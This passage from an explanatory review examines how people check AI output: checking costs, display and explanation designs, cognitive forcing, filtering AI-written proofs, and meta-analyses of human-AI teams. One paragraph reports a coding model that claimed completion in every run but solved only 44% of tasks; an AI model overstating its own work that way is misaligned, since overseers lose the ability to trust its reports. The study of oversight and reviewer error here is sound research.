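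For the final study, the researchers built a display that linked a checklist of requirements to the trace, and tested it against the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the gain came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). The researchers suspect that this was because of the green check marks, which showed a requirement as met whenever the agent's own trace claimed it was.

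With the new display, these people spent an average of 234 seconds on the wrong answers they accepted and 230 seconds on those they caught, so rushing alone does not explain the misses. They often checked the parts where it was clear what counted as correct, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Some people also relaxed the criterion as they went along. One had asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that one of the six was missing, and decided that five were probably enough.

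A pilot study suggests that people partly recognise this problem. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave mathematical problems to students and academic staff who could use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct. The share of people who thought their solution was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were correct, and 13.8 points higher than the share who thought they could prove it. Only 23 people took part in that round and there was no control group, so this is weak evidence.

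Some people check AI output when it looks suspicious, but this can't catch an error that looks plausible, like the headcount of 1,240. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said always. About a quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits and did not measure how many errors they caught.

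### When does a full check pay?

Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they didn't check because the task was unimportant or because checking would use up the time they were trying to save. Skipping a check can be the right decision if errors are rare and minor enough.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out the calculation with a brief containing nine financial figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that escapes costs 600 minutes of work later. If the AI gets a brief wrong with probability q, skipping the check costs 600 × q minutes on average. A full check therefore pays when

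q > cost of checking ÷ cost of an escaped error = 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

At an error rate of 2%, skipping the check loses an average of 12 minutes per brief, less than the 27 minutes the check would take. The average loss rises to 30 minutes at 5%, which makes the check just worth doing, and to 180 minutes at 30%.

This calculation assumes that a full check catches every error. If it catches only half, the break-even error rate doubles to 9%, because each check prevents half as much damage. The rate also depends on who loses the time. Suppose that a full check does catch every error, but the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to each one, and the client or another department bears the rest. Checking then saves the reviewer time only if the AI is wrong more than 45% of the time. A reviewer could therefore sensibly skip the check and let through many errors that would have been worth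 the organisation's time to catch.

A reviewer also has to know the error rate, and a few clean drafts are poor evidence of it. If someone fully checks 20 drafts and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 4.5% takes about 67 clean drafts in a row.

Lijo tested the rule on an AI reviewer, a Claude model, not on people. Its instructions stated how long a check takes, how much time an escaped error wastes, and the drafter's supposed error rate. When that rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs, and from 10% upwards it checked every line. Lijo then told it the rate was 3% when it was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when it was given the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking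 per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. Because the reviewer was given both times in its instructions, we can learn little from its good arithmetic about what a busy employee would do.

### Are reviewers biased or economising?

Some of the evidence for bias might therefore show people making sensible use of limited time. Even a falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become careless. Lijo also models a reviewer who can stop searching at any point and who makes the best possible trade-off between time spent and errors missed. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. This ideal reviewer searches less as the AI improves. When the share of drafts in which the AI is wrong drops from 10% to 2%, the reviewer still lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, but the catch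 rate falls from about 92% to 58%.

Accepting an answer one disagrees with can also be sensible. In 144 cases in Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both, and a citation seemed to support the AI. The AI was right in 121 of these cases. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, so they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. They would then have missed all 23 of the AI's errors in this group, but they could not have known in advance which cases those were. If wrong treatments do much more harm than right ones do good, these counts alone are not enough to decide how far physicians should defer.

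Other results are harder to explain as people saving time or effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants spent about four minutes on the wrong answers they accepted. With the new display, they missed just as many errors but felt more confident, whereas someone who knowingly skips a check should feel less sure. Jones and colleagues' students had no lookups to skip. Their adviser had been wrong on all four previous two-choice questions, so its advice was a reason to pick the other answer. Yet 61% of the students who were unsure adopted its answer, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

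Many results fit both accounts. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants did a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, in 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it, 60.0% got it right, in 26.2 minutes. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have decided that a low-stakes exercise wasn't worth another ten minutes. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

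To test whether reviewers miss errors through bias or because they skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling people the AI's true error rate. Reviewers who are saving effort should check more when an error would matter more to them, or when they learn that the AI is wrong more often than they thought. If they check no more than before, that is evidence of bias. Researchers could also record which sources people open. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line exposing the error, and missed the error only when it had not looked up such a line. If people show the same pattern, organisations could reduce missed errors by telling reviewers the true error rate and making checks quicker. If people open the right page and still approve the wrong figure, organisations would have to change the review itself, such as by having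 reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

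## Which ways of checking catch more errors?

An organisation can change what reviewers compare an AI's answer with, whether they form their own view first, and how much they judge at a time. Researchers have tried all three, but few studies report all of the catch rate, the false-rejection rate and the time spent, so comparing the results requires some calculation.

### The full source, retrieved passages or an AI explanation

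Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of material that people could check an answer against. They recruited 162 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed them answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. There were five answers per article, such as where the study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had also asked the AI for plausible false ones, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta.

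Participants in three groups of 54 marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open and search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
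| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-rejection rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues report the first three rows. The times cover only correct judgements. The other two rows are calculated from accuracy and acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Per 100 answers, the group with the full article judged 85.7 correctly and accepted 71.5. Both numbers include the correct answers that people accepted, so the difference of 14.2 is the number of errors they caught minus the number they missed. With 30 errors in all, they caught about 22 and missed about 8, a catch rate of 74%.

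People with explanations missed about 18 of every 30 errors, and they did significantly worse on the wrong answers than either of the other groups. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because people with explanations rejected hardly any correct answers. A manager who saw only accuracy and time might well choose the explanations. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, this group would still have missed three in five errors but would have had the highest accuracy of the three, about 95%.

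Under the standard version of signal detection theory, the three groups had similar sensitivity (about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations). This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's output.

This is partly because of how the researchers obtained the explanations. They asked an AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. Sometimes the AI instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so participants had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. Participants also had no article to compare it with. In effect, they were doing general review of a second AI output. An AI instructed to look for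 faults might have helped them more.

Irons and colleagues also draw on older automation research, which suggests that tools that gather information often help people, while tools that recommend a decision can lead them to stop thinking about the task. People given explanations trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for people given the full article).

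The passages had the opposite drawback, since people who saw them rejected about one in six correct answers. Irons and colleagues suspect that people tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it. Accuracy on simple answers, such as a place name, did not differ significantly between the groups, but on lists and summaries it was significantly higher with the full article than with the explanations.

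Catch rates at work could be lower than any of these, because reviewers in an office may not open the material at all. The researchers excluded a participant's answers on an article if the participant had left most of the material unopened.

### When do explanations help?

Earlier work with a much weaker model found a similar pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool readers. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included a verdict. The two groups were about equally accurate (73% and 74%), but participants with the passages took 2.53 minutes per claim and those with the explanations took 1.01. The groups' results differ when the claims are split by whether the AI's verdict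 was right.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People with a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. When they did resist it, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without a source. Adding the explanation to the passages brought no significant benefit over the passages alone, and took slightly longer. (Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried evidence without a verdict on people who judge AI output.)

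Arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people then did worse on claims where a single explanation would have been right. How well people did depended on how bad the false argument was. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons. The AI's argument against it cited Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction. Another claim falsely ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The argument for it repeated that he was third, and the argument against it put him fifth. Both read well, and a reader could only tell which was right by checking a baseball record.

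*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations do help under some conditions. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

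The line made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the route oneself is hard. A written route ("left, up, right" and so on) did no better than the suggestion alone. In one small version with 15 people, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

These results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. The maze is also independent evidence, and everyone knows what counts as a fault. The CSIRO explanations offered neither advantage. Real explanations can also hide errors, whereas the researchers in the maze study made sure the errors were visible.

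Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the stakes, a version of the test Lijo proposes for telling bias from saving effort. In an experiment with 114 people, a correct answer earned 1 cent in one half and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents, as one would expect if some of their overreliance came from saving effort.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

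Cognitive forcing features make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for it or commit to an answer of their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

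Cognitive forcing helped people catch more wrong advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made them less likely to accept correct advice. It may have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from having people answer before they see the AI's classification. They tested 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise.

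The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. In the trial, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy on those last ten is therefore the share of the AI's errors they caught, which was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who decided before seeing it.

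The researchers had predicted the opposite. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but scores in the last block varied widely, and a gap of that size between two groups of 24 could be chance. The trial is stronger evidence that deciding first did not help than that it did harm.

In the group that decided first, people's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but from the second block onwards their final answers, given after seeing the AI's answers, were less accurate than their initial ones. They also lost confidence in their initial answers before they lost trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

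Deciding before seeing the AI's answer keeps people from anchoring on it, but doesn't help them work out who is right if the AI then disagrees. A physician who hears a murmur and then sees "normal" from a system that is supposedly 96% accurate can only listen again. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study also decided first, and still gave up some correct answers. Deciding first may work better when people can look something up to settle a disagreement, but the heart-sound trial didn't test that.

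The trial's blocks always came in the same order, and the AI failed faster than a real product probably would. In the last block, the researchers also paired the sound of one recording with the image of another as an extra sign of malfunction. This mismatch makes the two catch rates a poor guide to ordinary practice.

### Claims, tests and proofs

An organisation can change how much of an output people judge at once, instead of changing the order. In claim-by-claim decomposition, people split the output into separate statements, as the colleague did with the factory paragraph, and check whether each one agrees with its source. This can't show whether the list of statements is complete, or whether the recommendation to buy the factory follows from the facts.

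Splitting can also create false alarms. A checker who sees only "The rise was due to the four-day week" can't tell what rose, and might reject a true statement. The lists and summaries in the CSIRO experiment seem well suited to splitting, because a list of three threats to an animal contains three claims, but Irons and colleagues didn't test this.

People can check software with executable tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A pass shows that this version of the program behaved as expected in that case, but not that it will in untested cases. The expected result may also be wrong, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench showed. Even so, running the code is much better than relying on the AI's claim that it has finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four AI models on 50 programming tasks. One model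 submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Machine-checked proofs give the strongest guarantee. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes covers every case in the statement, including ones nobody thought to test. However, the statement may not capture what people wanted. Suppose an engineer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement, because the statement doesn't require the program to keep the items. Somebody still has to read the statement and judge whether it captures what people wanted.

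### Separating the search for errors from the check

Most research proofs still need human readers because putting a proof into a form that a machine can check takes a lot of work. AI systems can now write candidate proofs faster than experts can read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a method for rejecting as many wrong candidates as possible before an expert sees them. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare and valuable, so the researchers limit the share of correct proofs that a method may reject, such as 5%, and compare methods by the share of wrong proofs they catch within that limit.

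OSVerify works in three steps:

1. An AI model divides the proof into two parts and usually divides each part again. It looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text available.
2. A validator, which is also an AI model, examines one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts is the error's score.
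3. The proof receives the highest score of any of its proposed errors, since one fatal error is enough. OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

The main comparison was with voting, in which the same model judges the whole proof 16 times. The table shows the catch rates with the open model gpt-oss-120b and a false-rejection limit of 5%.

| Problem set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
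|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, 46% fewer wrong proofs reached the experts than with voting, or 57% fewer with a validator that the researchers had trained for the task. How much reading this saves depends on how rare correct proofs are. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, the number of proofs an expert reads for each correct one is

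1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − f)).

Suppose 5% of the candidate proofs are correct and either filter wrongly rejects 5% of those. At the catch rates for research problems, an expert would read 13.8 proofs for each correct one after voting and 9.4 after OSVerify, compared with 20 without filtering.

The saving in expert hours may be smaller than the saving in proofs, because the wrong proofs that get through probably contain subtler errors, which take longer to find. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the catch rate, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. The results also depend heavily on the limit on false rejections. When the researchers allowed none on Putnam100, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b rejected nothing, while the trained version still caught 85.8% of the wrong proofs.

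Outside the benchmarks, and with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revisions. The method can therefore find errors that earlier checks missed, but its catch rate here is unknown because nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

Nie and colleagues think separating the two jobs helps because confirming a specific error is easier than finding one in a long text. On the research problems, they compared how well the same model judged specific errors and whole proofs. The model would rank a serious error above a false alarm about 90% of the time, but it would put a correct proof and a wrong one in the right order only 68% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because errors and proofs are different kinds of item. All of these measurements also come from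 AI models, so they don't show how much human reviewers would gain from dividing the work.

### What does the extra structure cost?

The CSIRO results give a rough estimate of how much extra time it takes to catch more errors. Per 100 answers, people with passages spent about 13 minutes longer than people with explanations. At an error rate of 30%, they caught 12 more errors, or about one per extra minute, but also wrongly rejected 10 more correct answers.

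Suppose the AI improves until only 3% of its answers are wrong, while people's catch and false-rejection rates stay the same. People with passages would then catch about one more error than people with explanations, in an extra 13 minutes. They would also reject about 15 correct answers in every 100, compared with 2 for people with explanations, and somebody would have to recheck those answers. People with the full article would reject about 9 correct answers but spend 34 minutes longer than the group with explanations. When the AI is strong, much of the extra work in structured checking can come from false alarms.

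Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of material together. A reviewer could then start with the passages and open the article only when they don't settle the question. This seems sensible, but their experiment gave each person only one kind.

Structured checking also fails when the evidence is incomplete. For 18.5% of the claims in Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages lacked information people needed to reach a verdict, and people judged those claims less accurately. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found a couple of tours in the passages but nothing about eleven, and marked the claim as true. Participants could only answer "true" or "false", so this one couldn't record that the evidence was insufficient.

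## What do the meta-analyses of human–AI combinations find?

Catching more errors doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI together will beat the better of the two working alone. Experiments testing this have had conflicting results, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses.

### How do researchers pool such different experiments?

Suppose 20 people sort customer complaints on their own and get 72% right on average. Another 20 do it with an AI's suggestions and get 77%. The standard deviation in each group is 10 points. Hedges' g is then

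g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation.

J corrects for small samples. With n people in total, J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n − 2) − 1), which is 0.98 for the 40 people here. So g = 0.98 × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.49.

With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 1.12, so the AI might have done slight harm or a lot of good. With 200 people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 0.30 to 0.70. A meta-analysis gets a similar gain in precision by averaging many experiments and giving more weight to the more precise ones.

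A plain average would assume that every result is independent of the others. But an experiment that tests four ways of displaying an AI's advice against one control group produces four effects. If that control group happened to do badly, all four displays will look good. A three-level random-effects model allows for this by treating each observed effect as a sum of four parts:

observed effect = overall average + something particular to the experiment + something particular to that condition or measure + sampling error.

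A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs between experiments, and estimates both the average effect and how widely the effects vary.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. These 74 papers reported 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes.

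| The combination compared with | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better performer alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination got about 2 fewer answers right in 100 than the better performer alone. The loss is small, and the estimate is fairly stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect, experiment or paper was left out.

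The combination did better than the human and, if anything, better than the AI, but worse than the better of the two. This can happen when the human is better in some experiments and the AI in others. In one invented experiment, the human scores 60, the AI 80 and the combination 75. In another, the human scores 80, the AI 60 and the combination 78. Across both, the human and the AI each average 70 and the combination averages 76.5, but in each experiment the better of the two scores 80 alone. An organisation that doesn't know whether its staff or its AI is better at a task might therefore gain from combining them, while one that knows would on average lose a little.

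### Does it matter who is better alone?

The AI alone outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 effects, and the human did better in the other 121. On average, the combination beat the human alone when the human was the better performer (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Which of the two performed better alone made a clearer difference than any other feature Vaccaro and colleagues examined.

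They illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants saw an item and the AI's answer, and sometimes also a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

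Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Thomas Malone repeats it in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the paper. The two tasks make a good comparison because they used the same design and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

However, they also differ in ways that have nothing to do with who is better. A hotel review is either real or fake, so 55% is barely better than tossing a coin, and participants who disagreed with the AI had very little to go on. The bird task had more than two possible answers, so when a person and the AI name the same bird, they are less likely to have agreed by accident. The same difference appears across the whole meta-analysis. Tasks with two possible answers had a pooled g of −0.53, and those with several categories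 0.11. Answer format might therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of relative ability. (There are also mathematical reasons why a weaker partner finds it hard to improve on a stronger one.)

Combinations also improved more on the human alone where the AI was the better of the two (by 0.74) than where the human was (by 0.40). Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies have found augmentation because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In the hotel task, people's accuracy rose by 14 points, but it would have risen by 18 if they had accepted every suggestion. One of the paper's peer reviewers remarked that Google and Photoshop also augment people in this sense, and persuaded the researchers to stop calling augmentation "weak synergy".

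### The 2026 update

Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update, on generative AI, shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. Its AI agents started from 1,759 records and repeatedly collected the papers that cited, or were cited by, each study they included, which gave them 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers.

Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61, 1,955 effects). They again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), though this comparison uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments.

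The update counts against an optimistic reading of the 2024 data, in which synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for 2022–23. Vaccaro also told MIT Sloan that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems, because people can draft and revise material with it over several rounds. If generative AI had made synergy normal, the update should have shown it. But the update doesn't show that synergy has become harder to achieve, because the two confidence intervals overlap a lot and the new estimate shrank to −0.20 when the researchers dropped eight outlying experiments. The two datasets also aren't one continuous series, because the update excluded simple classifiers and systems in which a hidden person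 plays the AI.

Publication bias is a bigger worry for augmentation than for synergy. In both meta-analyses, small experiments reported larger gains over people alone than large experiments did, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. For synergy, this pattern was not significant on the usual test in either analysis. Researchers would probably rather publish gains than losses, so the bias is unlikely to have produced a negative average.

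### How well did the AI agents do their job?

An AI-run meta-analysis is AI output, so someone has to check it. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages: screening abstracts, deciding which papers to include, and extracting the numbers. They did the checks themselves instead of using independent raters, reported no agreement rates, and described the process as a sanity check.

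They also had a different AI model audit 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they sound because the agents rejected most of what they read. Only about 16% of records passed screening, so an auditor who rejected everything would have agreed with about 84% of the decisions in a typical random sample. At the inclusion stage, rejecting everything would have produced about 83% agreement, the same as the real auditor's rate. Vaccaro and colleagues say the auditor's disagreements at this stage all involved papers whose full text it couldn't open, which makes them less worrying but leaves those decisions unchecked. An agent that wrongly rejects an abstract at screening removes the study for good,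 and a sample of 30 contains too few eligible papers to show how often this happens.

The extraction audit is better evidence because it compared specific numbers field by field. It found no errors in 30 papers, but the extraction could still contain errors for up to about 10% of all papers. The two models may also misread a confusing paper in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this and call for larger, independent audits.

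### Explanations, division of labour and type of task

Both analyses look for features of experiments that go with better or worse results, which meta-analysts call moderators.

| Feature | 2024: synergy (g) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better performer alone | AI −0.54, human 0.46 | More augmentation where the AI was better (p = 0.007) |
| Type of task | Decisions −0.27, creation 0.19 | The AI's lead over people was larger in decisions than in creation |
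| AI explanation | With −0.25, without −0.21 | More augmentation with an explanation (p = 0.002) |
| Division of labour | With 0.22, without −0.24 | More augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) |

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with more augmentation, but Vaccaro and colleagues claim no such association with synergy. Explanations could raise people's scores without helping them catch any errors, by persuading them to accept a stronger AI's answers more often. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only explanations did accept more answers, including wrong ones. So the 2026 result only weakly supports using explanations as a tool for reviewers.

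Creation tasks have an open-ended answer, such as a text or an image. The 2024 average for these tasks was 0.19 across 34 effects, which was not significantly different from zero but was significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the idea or inside knowledge here while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

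That explanation implies that people and AI should do different parts of a job, but the 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which researchers fixed such a division beforehand:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on specific features of a patient's movement, and the AI then produced the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input.
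- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI wrote summaries and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those that people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Editing a finished draft, the arrangement most like ordinary review, was the only one of the three without synergy. In the other two, people contributed something before the AI produced its final answer, or worked on cases the AI had not answered. Three experiments are too few to establish a rule, but the 2026 result fits this pattern.

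That result is also tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Ten independent tests of features that made no difference would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split. The researchers treat these associations as ideas for future experiments.

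### Would people do better if they could learn?

Most people in these experiments had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants could practise, how many cases they saw and whether they were told the right answers. In the typical study, people completed 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and these accounted for 98 of the 370 effects.

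The table shows their estimates of synergy, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Studies without AI explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Among studies with explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback was associated with synergy as if it was not, which is fairly strong evidence of an association. For all studies together, that ratio was only 2.4. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that people need feedback to learn which explanations they can trust. Similarly, students in a study by Jones and colleagues became wary of an AI adviser with a bad record only if they learned the correct answers.

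The main weakness is that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so researchers who chose to give it may have made other choices that favoured synergy. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each of the original analysis's moderators in turn, and the direction of the results did not change. But the estimate for feedback with explanations comes from 24 effects in at most five papers, and its interval includes zero. It is also unclear why Berger and colleagues report 172 effects with explanations when the 2024 paper, from which they took that coding, lists 142.

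Even if feedback helps, it may do so by teaching people to defer to the AI. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. That alone can't produce synergy, because people must also learn which of the AI's answers to reject. Average scores over a whole session don't show whether they did.

The published version has a more careful title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and its abstract calls for experiments that vary learning opportunities directly. The word "crucial" in the original title was too strong for a comparison between studies. But the reanalysis shows that the 2024 average mostly describes people who are new to the AI and never find out when it was wrong, unlike a reviewer who has checked one system's drafts against sources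 for a year.

### How much does the average tell a particular organisation?

In the 2024 analysis, 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between effects rather than sampling error. About three-quarters of all the variation was between experiments, and most of the rest was between conditions or measures within the same experiment.

The spread of the true effects matters more in practice. Their variance was 1.19, so their standard deviation was about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. The raw results look similar, since 140 of the 315 effects (44%) for decision tasks with accuracy scores were positive.

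Combinations fall short of the better performer on average, but that average would be a poor prediction about any one workplace. Knowing that the AI is stronger improves the prediction only somewhat, because by the same rough calculation, about a third of the true effects in that group would still be positive. Vaccaro and colleagues found features that explain some of the variation, but say that much of it remains unexplained. Variation was also very high in the 2026 data, at 93.8% for synergy.

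We also have no truly independent replication. The update used almost entirely new studies, but the same three researchers ran it with the same statistical model. Berger and colleagues are a separate team, but they reused the 2024 data. Other teams have published meta-analyses on related questions, such as clinicians working with language models (Wang and colleagues, 2026) and generative AI in creative work (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). Vaccaro and colleagues drew on the studies in both when assembling their starting set, so the evidence overlaps.

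### Did researchers choose the wrong tasks?

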